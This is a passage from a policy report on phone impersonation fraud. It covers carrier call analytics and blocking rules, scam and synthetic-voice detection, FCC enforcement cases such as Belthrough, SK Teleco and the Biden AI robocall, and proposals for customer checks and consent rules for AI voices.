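A stolen number would be much less useful to an impostor if it didn't receive login codes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets digital identity standards for federal agencies, and many companies follow them. Its current guidance, from 2025, classes codes sent by text or phone call as "restricted". An organisation may still use them, but it must offer an alternative, warn users of the risk and plan for a time when the method is no longer acceptable. NIST also advises checking for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code.

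Some financial regulators have gone further. In July 2024, Singapore's central bank and banking association said the major retail banks would stop using one-time codes within three months for logins by customers who had a digital token on their phone. The United Arab Emirates' central bank gave banks until March 2026 to stop sending codes by text and email.

The usual replacements for texted codes are approval in the bank's app and passkeys. A passkey is a secret key, stored on the user's device or synced between their devices, that signs a challenge from the website. Moving the victim's number to another SIM doesn't move the key. But if the bank texts a code to let customers back in after they lose their phones, an impostor with a stolen number can claim to have lost the phone and get in the same way.

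## How well can carriers spot fraud from calling patterns?

Checking a number can't expose an impostor who has rented or stolen it, so carriers also use call analytics. They score calls on traffic patterns, reputation and complaints to decide which to label or block. This works well against callers who dial thousands of people from one number. A campaign that makes a few calls from each of many numbers is harder to catch unless someone can link the numbers.

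### How a call gets its score

When an impostor's call reaches the customer's carrier, the carrier has a moment to assess it before the phone rings, often with help from an analytics company.

1. The carrier checks the signature, if there is one, and notes the attestation and which company signed.
2. It compares the calling number with a "do not originate" list of numbers that should never make calls.
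3. It looks up the number's history. This can include how many calls the number has made, how long they lasted, how many people answered, how long the number has been in use and how many complaints it has attracted. It can also include calls to decoy lines, which are unused numbers that nobody has a good reason to ring.
4. Software combines this evidence into a score, an estimate of how likely the call is to be unwanted or illegal.
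5. The carrier compares the score with its thresholds. It delivers a low-scoring call normally, adds a label such as "Scam Likely" to a doubtful one, and blocks a call with a very high score.

The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) gives examples of evidence that a carrier may reasonably use, including large bursts of calls, short average call durations, a low share of completed calls and numbers dialled in sequence. The carrier can also consider whether the originating provider has a record of sending unwanted robocalls.

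A C attestation is a weak clue that a call is a robocall, but the signer's reputation can make it much stronger. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 7.8% of all C calls as robocalls, compared with 69% of those from the ten signers with the highest robocall rates. Some of that gap exists because TransNexus picked those signers for their robocalls. Wrong attestations can also distort the score.

Calling patterns mostly describe a number's earlier calls, so a number making its first call has no answer rate or complaints on record. The carrier also can't know how long the current call will last.

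AI calling agents also weaken some of the usual clues. People hang up quickly on recordings, so calls in a traditional robocall campaign are short on average. An agent that keeps people talking for four minutes looks more like an ordinary subscriber, and one that researches people before calling them doesn't need to dial numbers in sequence.

### What US carriers must block and may block

A "do not originate" list can include numbers that their owners use only to receive calls, such as a tax office's helpline. It can also include numbers that are invalid, that no provider holds, or that a provider holds but has not put into use.

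The FCC first allowed providers to block calls from such numbers in 2017. Every US provider on a call's route has had to block them since December 15, 2025, according to the FCC's *Effective Date for Rule Requiring All Providers to Block* (2025).

Providers can choose their own lists of numbers to block, but the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) sets a minimum. Each list must include any receive-only government number whose agency asks for protection, and any receive-only private number that impostors have used and whose owner asks for protection. Somos wanted the FCC to require a fuller list and told it that about 70% of possible ten-digit numbers aren't held by any carrier. The FCC refused because some providers' older equipment can't store a list that long. It expects providers with longer lists further along a call's route to block calls that a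 shorter list misses.

These lists produce few false alarms because honest callers have no reason to show the numbers on them. But the lists do little against a careful impostor, who can show a number that is in use.

Blocking based on analytics is voluntary, and the FCC declined in 2025 to make it compulsory. The rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, treat the main cases differently:

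| Reason for blocking | Required or allowed | Can the customer opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| Number is on the provider's "do not originate" list | Required | No |
| Analytics suggest the call is unwanted | Allowed | Yes |
| Call fits a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal | Allowed, with human oversight | No |
| Call comes directly from a provider that the FCC has ordered others to cut off | Required | No |

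The FCC's rules protect a carrier from liability if it meets the conditions for analytics. It must apply its analytics without favouring particular companies, take account of attestations where available, and not add a charge to the customer's bill.

### Why a good detector is often wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad calls and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, and that 3.2% of calls are bad, which is TransNexus's figure for robocalls in August 2026.

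Out of 10,000 calls, 320 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 304 of them. It also flags 194 of the 9,680 legitimate calls. Of the 498 flagged calls, about 61% are fraudulent and 39% are legitimate.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common bad calls are. If the carrier wants to find only fraud, and fraud makes up a tenth of those robocalls, just 13% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In a laboratory test where half the calls are bad, 98% would be correct.

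If only 61% of alarms are correct, that might be acceptable for labeling calls, because the customer can still answer, but it is far too low for blocking them. For 95% of alarms to be correct at the 3.2% rate, the detector could flag at most about one legitimate call in 600, a twelfth of the assumed error rate. This is a good reason for carriers to label many more calls than they block.

The true rate of bad calls is poorly known. US consumers reported an average of ten unwanted calls a week in a survey by the call-protection company Hiya, according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread*. An earlier Hiya estimate, which the FCC cited in 2025, was 13 spam or fraud calls a month. Altwlkany and colleagues calculate about 7.5 robocalls per person a month from another organisation's count. These figures cover different years and kinds of call, but even so,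 people could easily disagree about what a detector should find.

### Honest callers with suspicious patterns

A school closing for snow may place thousands of short calls within minutes. Parents want these calls, but the traffic has several of the features on the FCC's list.

Blocked callers used to have trouble finding out what had happened. TCN, which makes call-centre software, told the FCC that diagnosing one wrongful block and reporting it to the right provider took 10 to 20 hours of investigation. Since March 2026, a carrier that blocks an internet-based call because of analytics has had to return a code called 603+, which includes the words "Network Blocked" and contact details for complaints. If the call crosses older equipment, a generic code replaces 603+ and the contact details are lost.

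The carrier must give the caller a free point of contact and a status update within 24 hours. If it finds that the block was a mistake, it must promptly unblock the number. Customers can ask for a list of the calls that an optional blocking service stopped in the past 28 days.

The notice doesn't cover labels. A clinic whose reminders appear as "Scam Likely" hears the phone ring as usual and may notice only that fewer patients answer. Businesses can register their numbers with the main US analytics companies, but calls from registered numbers can still be labeled as spam or scams.

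The 603+ code may also help fraudsters. Their automated calling systems can read it as easily as a school's phone system can, and stop using a number as soon as a carrier blocks it. The FCC accepted a similar trade-off when it decided that callers should learn about blocks immediately, because delays would keep legitimate callers blocked for longer.

### What carriers have measured

The largest published figures come from India, where the mobile carrier Bharti Airtel introduced spam warnings across its network in September 2024. GSMA's *Bharti Airtel* reports that the carrier's software analyses 2.4 billion calls a day, using evidence such as call frequency and duration. The company says it scores more than 250 parameters and had flagged 71 billion calls by January 2026, according to *Airtel flags 71 billion spam calls since AI filter rollout*. That is roughly 150 million a day, or about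 6% of the calls analysed.

These numbers show that a carrier can score calls on a national scale, but not how often its warnings are right. If Airtel wrongly flagged 1% of good calls, it would issue more than 20 million false warnings a day. The company has acknowledged that it might flag legitimate businesses, and in May 2025 it began offering to display their names.

Airtel's early evidence suggests that warnings change behaviour only a little. TelecomTalk's *Airtel Says Flagged 8 Billion Spam Calls with AI Solution* reports that the number of customers answering spam calls fell by 12% in the first two and a half months.

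The reported effect on fraud is much larger. GSMA, citing India's Ministry of Home Affairs, says that financial losses fell by 68.7% and cybercrime on Airtel's network by 14.3%. If the two percentages cover the same cases, the average loss per case fell by about 63%. Call warnings alone can't easily explain that, but a drop in a few very large thefts might. An Airtel executive has cited the same ministry for a different claim, that Airtel's users experience 70% fewer scams than users of other networks. GSMA doesn't give the period or the figures for rival carriers, and its chair is Airtel's executive vice chairman, so its figures are weak evidence that the software caused the improvement.

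Other carriers mostly publish counts of blocked calls. Altwlkany and colleagues cite reports that Telefónica blocks almost half a million spam or fraudulent calls a day in Spain, and that SK Telecom blocked 250 million in South Korea in 2025. Such counts could rise because of better software, more fraud or more calls blocked by mistake. Bell Canada says its new AI feature can identify and flag spoofed calls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bell rolling out new tool to detect and flag spoofed phone calls* (2026).

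In the UK, O2 flags more than 50 million suspected scam calls a month. Hiya (2026), which supplies its technology, expects O2's new blocking service to stop 3 million calls a week, about a quarter of the calls O2 flags. O2 may be planning to block only the calls it is surest about.

Measuring errors requires knowing which calls were really bad, and the analytics companies often rely on their own classifications. Hiya (2023) reported that 10% of calls in 2022 were spam or fraud, but it counted the calls that Hiya itself had flagged, so the figure leaves out any bad calls Hiya missed. Blocking makes errors even harder to measure, because nobody hears what the caller would have said.

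Calls to decoy phone lines come closer to an independent test, since almost all of them are unwanted. But robocallers seem to recognise decoys. When the decoys in Altwlkany and colleagues' study answered and played a recording notice instead of rejecting calls, the number of calls sometimes fell tenfold. A carrier that tested its software on decoy calls would therefore be testing it mostly on less careful callers.

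A more convincing evaluation would take a random sample of calls, including ones the software let through, and ask the recipients what happened. The carriers' public figures above don't include such an evaluation, the thresholds, the share of honest callers flagged or the share of fraud missed. Carriers have a decent argument for keeping thresholds secret, because fraudsters who knew them could stay just below them, but it doesn't apply to error rates.

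### A campaign spread over 5,000 numbers

Suppose an impostor makes 100,000 calls a day from 5,000 rented numbers. Each number makes 20 calls, about as many as a busy plumber might make. Carrier software that flags numbers at 100 calls a day would miss all of them. A carrier that serves a third of the people called would see only six or seven calls from each number.

Many of the numbers used in real campaigns already make few calls that an observer can see. In Altwlkany and colleagues' records, the median caller number made six calls to the decoy phone numbers over the 254-day study. The busiest 1% of numbers made 24.4% of the calls, so blocking them would help but leave about three-quarters of the calls. The decoys are a tiny fraction of all phone numbers, so a number that called them six times may have called thousands of other people. A large carrier would see more of that activity.

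The 5,000 numbers are much easier to spot as a group. If one customer rented them all, the originating provider can see 100,000 calls a day on a single account. If the impostor splits them among 100 accounts, the accounts may share a payment card or an internet address. The calls may enter the network through the same provider and follow the same route. The numbers may also start calling at the same minute, stop together and almost never receive personal calls.

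Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether timing and shared targets could reveal links between caller numbers. They connected two numbers if both had called the same decoy within 24 hours, then looked for clusters. To check the clusters, they compared call transcripts. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.728 between US callers in the same cluster and 0.516 between those in different clusters, where 1 is the most similar. So the method tended to group callers who said similar things, even though it didn't use the content of their calls. The check covered only 1,459 of the roughly 202,000 US numbers in the analysis, because few had usable transcripts.

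Since March 2026, when the caller ID app Truecaller confirms a scam number, it has also flagged other numbers that appear to belong to the same operation, including some nobody has reported. *Truecaller blocks fraud rings with new scam system* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the typical group has about 26 numbers and the largest had almost 45,000. Truecaller says the system raised the number of fraudulent calls and messages it stops from 60 million to 115 million a week. These are the company's own figures and don't include an error rate, but they suggest that this approach could catch a campaign that uses 5,000 numbers.

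Linking numbers can also spread a mistake. A hospital group might rent hundreds of numbers on one account and start its reminder calls at the same time each morning. These links are evidence that one organization controls the numbers, but they don't show fraud, so the software needs other evidence, such as a confirmed scam on one of the numbers. Even then, it might flag an innocent business that shares a calling platform with a fraudster.

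No single company has all the information. The originating provider knows the account and the payment method, but it may be careless or complicit. The terminating provider gets the complaints but can't see who paid for the number. Traceback can connect the complaints to the account, usually after people have received the calls.

The decoy method would also work less well against tailored calls. A robocaller who dials at random will soon hit decoys, but an AI agent calling people it has researched will reach an unused number only when its information is wrong. The calls could still be linked through accounts and payments, so the originating provider is again best placed to stop the campaign.

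### Listening for a scam

Software can also assess what the caller says. A phone can do this itself after the customer answers, so the audio doesn't have to go to a carrier or anyone else. Google's Scam Detection feature for Pixel phones uses a small AI model on the phone to follow the conversation and warn the user if it resembles a known type of scam, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google expanded Android's scam protections in October 2026, and that they now include hanging up on bank impostors.

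This kind of warning doesn't depend on whether the number is genuine, so it can catch an impostor whose call has an A attestation. Google designed Scam Detection to be off by default and to ignore calls from saved contacts. This protects privacy, but it also means the software won't analyze calls from an impostor who has taken over a relative's saved number through a SIM swap.

Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, tested a detector that analyzes a call's sound without a transcript. It divides the call into two-second pieces and examines five at a time, in order. It produces a score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds, giving each stretch of the call its own weight. Removing the part that tracks the order of the pieces reduced performance more than any other change.

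In the English test, the detector gave a fraudulent call a higher score than a legitimate one in 99.5% of possible pairs. But the test had only 320 conversations, half of them fraudulent, and speech software read them all aloud. Real calls have background noise and interruptions, and a far smaller share of them are fraudulent. The audio also had twice the sampling rate of a traditional phone line, so the result doesn't show how well the detector works on phone-quality sound.

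The ten-second score may come too early to help. The researchers trained the detector to judge whole conversations rather than to recognise fraud quickly, and nobody had marked where the evidence of fraud began. The detector considered at most the first 94 seconds of each English conversation. It would find little evidence if an AI agent spent its first call being friendly and asked for money three days later.

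A carrier could run similar software in its network to protect customers with older phones or landlines, but it would have to listen to private calls on a huge scale. US federal law prohibits phone companies from randomly monitoring calls except for quality checks. A customer's consent can make listening legal, but some states require consent from everyone on the call, and an impostor is unlikely to give it. Carriers can't listen to calls inside apps with end-to-end encryption, because only the two devices can decode the sound. Software on the phone could in principle analyze those calls if the operating system and the app allowed it.

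### Can software recognise a synthetic voice?

Synthetic-speech detectors look for traces that voice generators leave in the sound. Altwlkany and colleagues describe one, Telesonar, that uses the timing of breaths and the echo on the line. Detection is difficult on phone calls because traditional lines remove high frequencies and compress the rest, which can erase the traces or create misleading ones.

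Unfamiliar voice generators are a greater problem. In the ASVspoof 2021 challenge, an international competition between detectors, the best entry had an error rate of 1.3% on speech sent over phone and internet calling systems. This means that it missed 1.3% of synthetic clips and wrongly flagged the same share of human ones. A separate test used compressed audio and more than 100 voice generators, many of them unfamiliar to the detectors, and the best error rate was 15.6%. Detectors have improved since then, but so have generators, and an impostor can switch to a new one as soon as it comes out.

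Even with an error rate of 1.3%, a detector would flag more human callers than synthetic voices if only one call in 100 used a synthetic voice.

Older tests tell people from machines by questioning the caller, but AI calling agents, unlike recordings, can answer unexpected questions sensibly. RoboHalt, a virtual assistant that answers the phone and runs such a test, correctly classified various kinds of robocall 88.7% of the time. That result probably doesn't apply to current agents.

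Even perfect detection of synthetic voices wouldn't identify fraud, because many honest callers use them, including clinics sending reminders and some people who can't speak. US rules allow artificial-voice calls under certain conditions, often including the recipient's consent. The message must begin by stating who is responsible for it, and must give a phone number. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

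If a bank used an AI agent to warn customers about suspicious payments, its calls would set off the same alarm as an AI impostor's, while a human impostor's calls would not.

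## What has enforcement achieved?

In the US, enforcement falls mainly on phone companies, because they are easier to find than the callers who use them. The FCC can order all other providers to stop accepting calls from a company, and they have two business days to comply. In two recent cases, the FCC took about six months to issue that order, and neither company ever identified the customers behind the calls.

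### From a complaint to a cut-off

When someone reports a call that falsely claimed to be from a bank, the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) can trace it to its source. The trade association USTelecom runs the ITG, and the FCC has chosen it to trace such calls. The ITG asks that person's carrier which company handed over the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the originating provider, which should name its customer. Each company has 24 hours to answer, so a call that passed through five companies could take five days to trace. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the provider that signed the call.

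Tracing one call doesn't stop the next. For that, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau uses a three-step process, described in the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) against a provider called Belthrough:

1. **Notice.** The bureau sends the provider a list of suspect calls. The provider must investigate them, block them and any similar calls unless they turn out to be legal, and report what it found.
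2. **Initial order.** If the provider doesn't reply, gives an inadequate answer or keeps sending similar calls, the bureau asks why it shouldn't cut the provider off. Belthrough had 14 days to respond.
3. **Final order.** If the answer is still inadequate, every company that takes calls directly from the provider must block all of them, starting 30 days later.

The FCC can also remove a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database. It normally gives the company two 14-day periods to correct its filing, but if the violation is wilful, a single 10-day notice is enough. After the removal, no US provider may accept calls directly from the company, except emergency calls.

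The FCC combined the two procedures against Belthrough. According to the law firm TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough*, other providers had 30 days to comply with the blocking order but only two business days to comply with the removal. Because of this shorter deadline, the removal has most of the practical effect.

### Six months to remove a company

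SK Teleco, another originating provider, went through the same process a few months later.

| | Belthrough | SK Teleco |
|---|---|---|
| Traced calls listed in the notice | 7 | 29 |
| Notice | September 10, 2025 | December 2, 2025 |
| Company's reply | None | December 3 and 10, 2025 |
| Initial order | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 |
| Final order and removal | March 12, 2026 | June 12, 2026 |
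| Time from notice to final order | 183 days | 192 days |

The Belthrough notice concerned recorded calls that impersonated internet service providers. The ITG had given the FCC evidence in the case by September 2024, a year before the notice. Belthrough signed for the notice and did nothing else about it. The ITG then traced at least nine more calls to the company, from campaigns impersonating financial companies and border officials. Belthrough listed itself as the caller and said it had told its customer "to limit that traffic".

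Most of the delay was on the FCC's side. The FCC issued its initial order 148 days after Belthrough missed its September 24 deadline. A federal government shutdown accounts for 43 of those days. The rules allowed the FCC to finish much sooner, and it had no reply to evaluate.

SK Teleco better illustrates how a company can stall. The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) against it describes recorded calls in which "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart said that someone had ordered a $919.45 PlayStation 5 on the recipient's account. People who pressed 1 to cancel reached live operators, some of whom posed as federal officials and asked for Social Security numbers.

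In March and April 2025, the ITG sent SK Teleco traceback requests for 16 calls and got no answer. The FCC sent the company a notice almost eight months later. SK Teleco replied the next day that it had blocked the customer in April, and later said its spam filter had caught the requests. It also said it had answered the 16 requests or was doing so. The FCC checked with the ITG in March 2026 and found that SK Teleco still hadn't identified the customers.

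Before the final order, other providers were allowed to stop taking SK Teleco's calls if they gave the FCC their reasons, but no FCC order required them to. A company that ignores tracebacks can therefore stay in business for more than a year after the first suspect call.

It is unclear whether the calls used AI. ConsumerAffairs' *Telecom firm ordered to block Walmart-impersonation robocalls* describes AI voices called "Emma" and "Carl", but the FCC's final order describes the messages only as prerecorded. Either way, a person took over the call to collect the victim's information.

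In October 2026, the FCC ordered providers to block Digital Solutions (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). The company had failed to deal with suspected illegal robocalls and to correct its database filing, grounds similar to those in the Belthrough case.

### The robocall in Joe Biden's voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to the Associated Press. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

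Traceback was quick. By February 6, the state's attorney general had named the company believed to have made the calls and identified Lingo Telecom as the provider that put them on the network. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, soon admitted commissioning the calls.

Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls with an A attestation. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $1 million, which was half of what the FCC had proposed and about $250 for each call it had signed. If the FCC regularly imposed penalties on that scale, few providers could afford to sign calls carelessly. Lingo also agreed to give an A only to calls from numbers that it had itself assigned to the caller, which would have stopped it from vouching for the spoofed number.

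The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The following June, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Kramer claimed he had wanted to warn people about AI. The defence also argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it. The verdict concerned state election law, so it didn't cancel the federal fine, but Kramer told the Associated Press afterwards that he wouldn't pay.

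### Why the FCC can't collect its own fines

Kramer could refuse to pay because an FCC fine, formally a forfeiture order, doesn't by itself oblige anyone to pay. The Supreme Court confirmed this on June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined mobile carriers for mishandling customers' location data, including a $57 million fine for AT&T. The carriers argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial by deciding the facts and setting the penalty itself.

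The court ruled against them by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC may issue these orders without a jury because they aren't binding. A company that receives one can pay and appeal to a court that largely defers to the FCC's view of the facts, or it can refuse and wait for the Justice Department to sue. The department has five years to do so and must prove the whole case again, before a jury if the company wants one. Until the department wins, no interest builds up, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

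The five-year period for suing to collect Kramer's $6 million fine ends in September 2029. The Justice Department would have to decide that a trial was worth the cost, and then find enough assets to cover the fine.

The ruling probably matters more for established carriers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) notes that few carriers had refused to pay and waited for a lawsuit. More may do so now that the court has described forfeiture orders as nonbinding, but the firm thinks the prospect of a long investigation still gives the FCC considerable leverage.

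Robocallers had little reason to pay fines even before the ruling. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. That figure is old, but the obstacles to collecting fines remain, including defendants without assets and the need for the Justice Department to sue. They also make it hard to collect very large fines, such as the almost $300 million the FCC imposed in 2023 on a group that it said had made more than five billion robocalls about car warranties in three months.

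Enforcement is more promising against providers with a business to protect. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* reports that the FCC accuses Voxbeam of carrying scam calls from a foreign provider that wasn't in the database. The foreign provider was an existing customer, and Voxbeam had apparently never checked whether it had filed. The FCC reduced the proposed fine by 20% because Voxbeam had answered traceback requests quickly. That gives other providers a reason to cooperate, which SK Teleco evidently lacked.

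### Removals and what they count

The FCC removed 1,203 providers from the database in August 2025, three weeks after removing 185 others, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*. The 1,203 were among 2,411 providers that the FCC had told to correct their filings by the end of 2024.

The FCC removed these companies from its database for deficient filings, which are much weaker evidence of illegal calls than a traceback. Few of the companies could sign calls. When STI-GA, the board that governs call signing, compared the FCC's warning list with its own members, it found only 52 possible matches. By the end of 2025, just seven providers had lost their signing tokens because of a database removal.

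STI-GA revoked far more tokens for administrative reasons. Ninety-nine providers lost theirs for unpaid fees, and 40 of them later paid and got them back. Missing a $450 payment was enough to lose a token. Another 99 providers failed to supply the revenue data used to calculate fees, and 20 of those had returned by the end of the year. STI-GA's annual report mentions no revocations for false attestations, in which a provider vouches for numbers it hasn't checked, even though STI-GA has a complaints process for them.

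STI-GA was careful because a provider may let one filing lapse when it has another under the name of an owner or affiliate, and because mergers are common. Some removed providers quickly refiled and worked with the FCC to meet the rules. STI-GA doesn't say how many, so readers can't use its report to calculate a return rate or to distinguish honest companies that corrected their paperwork from dishonest ones that learned to file correctly.

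The FCC has also acted against smaller groups of companies. In March 2026 it told 35 companies to correct their filings, and in September it removed 14 of those companies, according to the FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026). The process again took more than five months.

Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown* reports that Ananya Traders, which the FCC ordered to file a proper robocall mitigation plan, had been linked to 298 tracebacks in the year to May 2025, almost six a week. Many involved impersonation of well-known brands. The company had already received a warning about its filing in 2024.

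Removing a few carriers that handle many illegal calls may do more to reduce those calls than removing a thousand companies for lapsed filings. The conferencing company ZipDX found that 25 carriers, about one in 440 of the companies in the database, accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. If the FCC removed all 25 and their callers gave up, illegal calls in ZipDX's sample would fall by 80%. If three-quarters of the calls moved to other carriers, the fall would be only 20%. The benefit depends on how easily the callers can find other carriers, which a snapshot of current traffic can't show.

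### Whether illegal calls have declined

The car-warranty campaign is the best example of a cut-off that worked. In July 2022, the FCC ordered US providers to stop carrying calls from the group behind it, and later reported that warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%. Blocking this one group made a visible difference because it was responsible for a huge number of similar calls. A campaign that varied its messages and spread its calls over many accounts would be harder to stop this way.

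Robocalls in general have not declined. Americans received an average of 2.56 billion a month from January to September 2025, up 20% from 2024 and the most in six years, according to a report by the consumer organisation US PIRG cited by Frank on Fraud (2025). But complaints to the FTC about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. This may be because carriers now label or block more calls, or because people have stopped answering unknown numbers and see no point in reporting them.

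Neither series measures what enforcement achieved, because nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it. But a six-year high would be surprising if enforcement had sharply reduced the number of providers willing to carry these calls.

In May 2023, nearly all the state attorneys general jointly sued Avid Telecom, accusing it of carrying billions of illegal calls. They said the ITG had notified the company at least 329 times about suspect traffic, and they named its owner and a senior employee as defendants. A lawsuit can hold a provider's owners responsible for how they handled such warnings, but it takes longer than removing the provider from the database.

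In August 2025, a task force of state attorneys general tried a faster method and sent warning letters to 37 providers. It reported in December that 13 of them were no longer in the database and 19 no longer appeared in tracebacks. This is encouraging given how little effort a letter takes, although the callers may have moved to providers that hadn't received one. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that the attorneys general have since advised the FCC on improving the database.

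### Proposals to check customers and other providers

The FCC published three sets of proposals between May and July 2026, all meant to stop illegal callers, or the companies that serve them, before anyone has to trace a call.

An originating provider already has to know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal calls off its network, but the rule doesn't specify what the provider must check. The FCC asked in the spring which details providers should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify, keep and recheck them.

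Stricter identity checks would make it more expensive to rent numbers under a false identity, by an amount per call that depends on how long each account lasts. Suppose false company papers cost an impostor $200. If the account stays open for 10,000 calls, the papers add 2 cents to each call. If the provider closes it after 500 calls, they add 40 cents, which is more than the 27 cents that an AI conversation cost in the earlier example. Identity checks therefore work best when providers also monitor accounts and close bad ones quickly.

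The checks would also create new stores of identity documents at thousands of companies, many of them small. In 2021, hackers stole data on more than 76 million people from the phone company T-Mobile, including many Social Security numbers. Such data can help impostors pass other companies' identity checks. A provider could reduce the risk by recording that it checked a document without keeping a copy, but investigators would then have less information. Some honest callers, such as people hiding from an abuser, also have good reasons not to give another company their address.

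The current rule requires a provider to take reasonable steps to make sure that its upstream providers, the companies sending it calls, aren't passing on a high volume of illegal traffic. In May the FCC proposed to specify those steps. A provider would have to collect and verify detailed information from each upstream company, review that company's compliance with FCC rules and monitor its traffic. The provider would also have to refuse or end service if the company was, or was likely to be, the source of illegal calls.

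I think this is the most useful of the three proposals. A company that took calls from SK Teleco could have been required to drop it in the spring of 2025, when the tracebacks went unanswered, instead of in June 2026. But large carriers might protect themselves by dropping any small provider that attracted a few tracebacks, possibly without the notice and chance to reply that the FCC's process gives.

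Cost is a reasonable objection to both proposals. A provider with a few hundred customers can't spread the cost of a compliance department the way a carrier with millions can. But smaller carriers have a much worse record of giving an A attestation to calls from invalid numbers, so exempting them would leave out many of the companies with the weakest checks. A better compromise would be to require more checks for customers who want hundreds of numbers or make thousands of calls, whatever the provider's size.

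The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposes stricter filing requirements and new ways to identify and remove dishonest providers. It also covers how to keep them out and what related companies must file. Belthrough and SK Teleco can't refile without the approval of two FCC bureaus, but that condition applies to the companies by name, so the people behind them may be able to return as another company unless the FCC can connect them to the new filing. Better information about ownership would help, though a dishonest owner could list a relative instead. In 2025 the FCC introduced a $10,000 base fine for false filings, but collecting it involves the same difficulties as collecting other fines.

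The FCC has also begun to restrict who can obtain numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the agency voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers. Direct access means getting numbers from the national numbering system instead of through another carrier. The vote was partly a response to fears of espionage. It will probably do little to reduce impersonation, because an impostor who needs 1,000 numbers can rent them from an ordinary American provider.

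### Consent for AI voices

US law generally requires callers to get consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, shortly after the Biden calls, the FCC unanimously confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The rule therefore covers an AI calling agent that poses as a bank, even if it uses a stock voice and a properly rented number.

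The consent rule helps investigators because they don't have to prove fraud. The Belthrough and SK Teleco notices were both based on recorded messages sent without consent. A provider that receives a traceback has to show that the people called had agreed, and an impostor won't have that evidence. Recipients can also sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, but they have to find the caller first.

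On August 31, 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to exempt noncommercial political calls. If the FCC agrees, any political caller could use an AI voice to call mobile phones without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the proposed conditions, including a limit of three calls from the same caller in 30 days and an automated way to opt out. These conditions already apply to such calls to home landlines. Club for Growth argues that political speech deserves at least the same treatment as calls about package deliveries, which the FCC has exempted.

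In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Stephen Rouzer (2026) of the National Consumer Law Center objects that the limit would mean little because so many campaigns and political committees could each make three calls. Rouzer also points out that callers would have ten days to honour an opt-out request. That could leave someone who opted out in the last week of a campaign with no protection before the vote.

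The exemption wouldn't legalise a repeat of the Biden call, since other laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply. But investigators would lose the simplest ground for acting against it, and would first have to show that the message was deceptive or that it wasn't really political.

Club for Growth had wanted the change in time for the midterm elections on November 3. The FCC took public comments on the petition until October 19 and had not decided by October 20. On October 30, the privacy organisation EPIC published its case against the petition without mentioning a ruling.

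### An operator who can rent new numbers within hours

Suppose an impostor using AI calling agents is a customer of a provider like Belthrough and makes 10,000 calls a day. Other providers had to start refusing Belthrough's calls 187 days after the FCC's notice. In that time, the impostor could make 1.87 million calls. After the cut-off, the impostor can open an account with another provider and still has the AI software, the list of targets and the record of earlier conversations.

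A final order also gives the next provider no information about the impostor. Belthrough named itself as the caller, and SK Teleco never named its customers, so neither order identifies a person whom other companies should refuse to serve. Even if a provider supplies a name, it may be false, or the person may be abroad. In the Biden case, investigators identified Kramer as the person responsible within weeks, but he lived in the US and talked openly about the calls.

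Penalties on providers can still affect such an operator by making willing providers scarce. If only a few dozen companies tolerate this kind of customer, as ZipDX's finding suggests, removing them quickly would force the operator to pay more or to deceive a careful provider. At two or three removals a year, new companies could easily replace those removed.

The threat of disconnection also works only against companies that the phone system can do without. If an impostor rents numbers from a major carrier under a false name, the FCC won't disconnect the carrier's millions of other customers. It can fine the carrier, which may now insist on a jury trial before paying, or it can require better checks on customers who rent numbers.

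## What would authenticate the caller and not only the number?

An impostor who loses one provider can rent numbers from another, and those numbers pass every check for spoofing. Several proposals would therefore give the person answering evidence of who is calling, such as a verified business name or a secret that only the real caller's phone holds. Under any of these proposals, an impostor can withhold the evidence, so it protects only people who notice that it is missing and refuse to continue.

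### Names that travel with the signature

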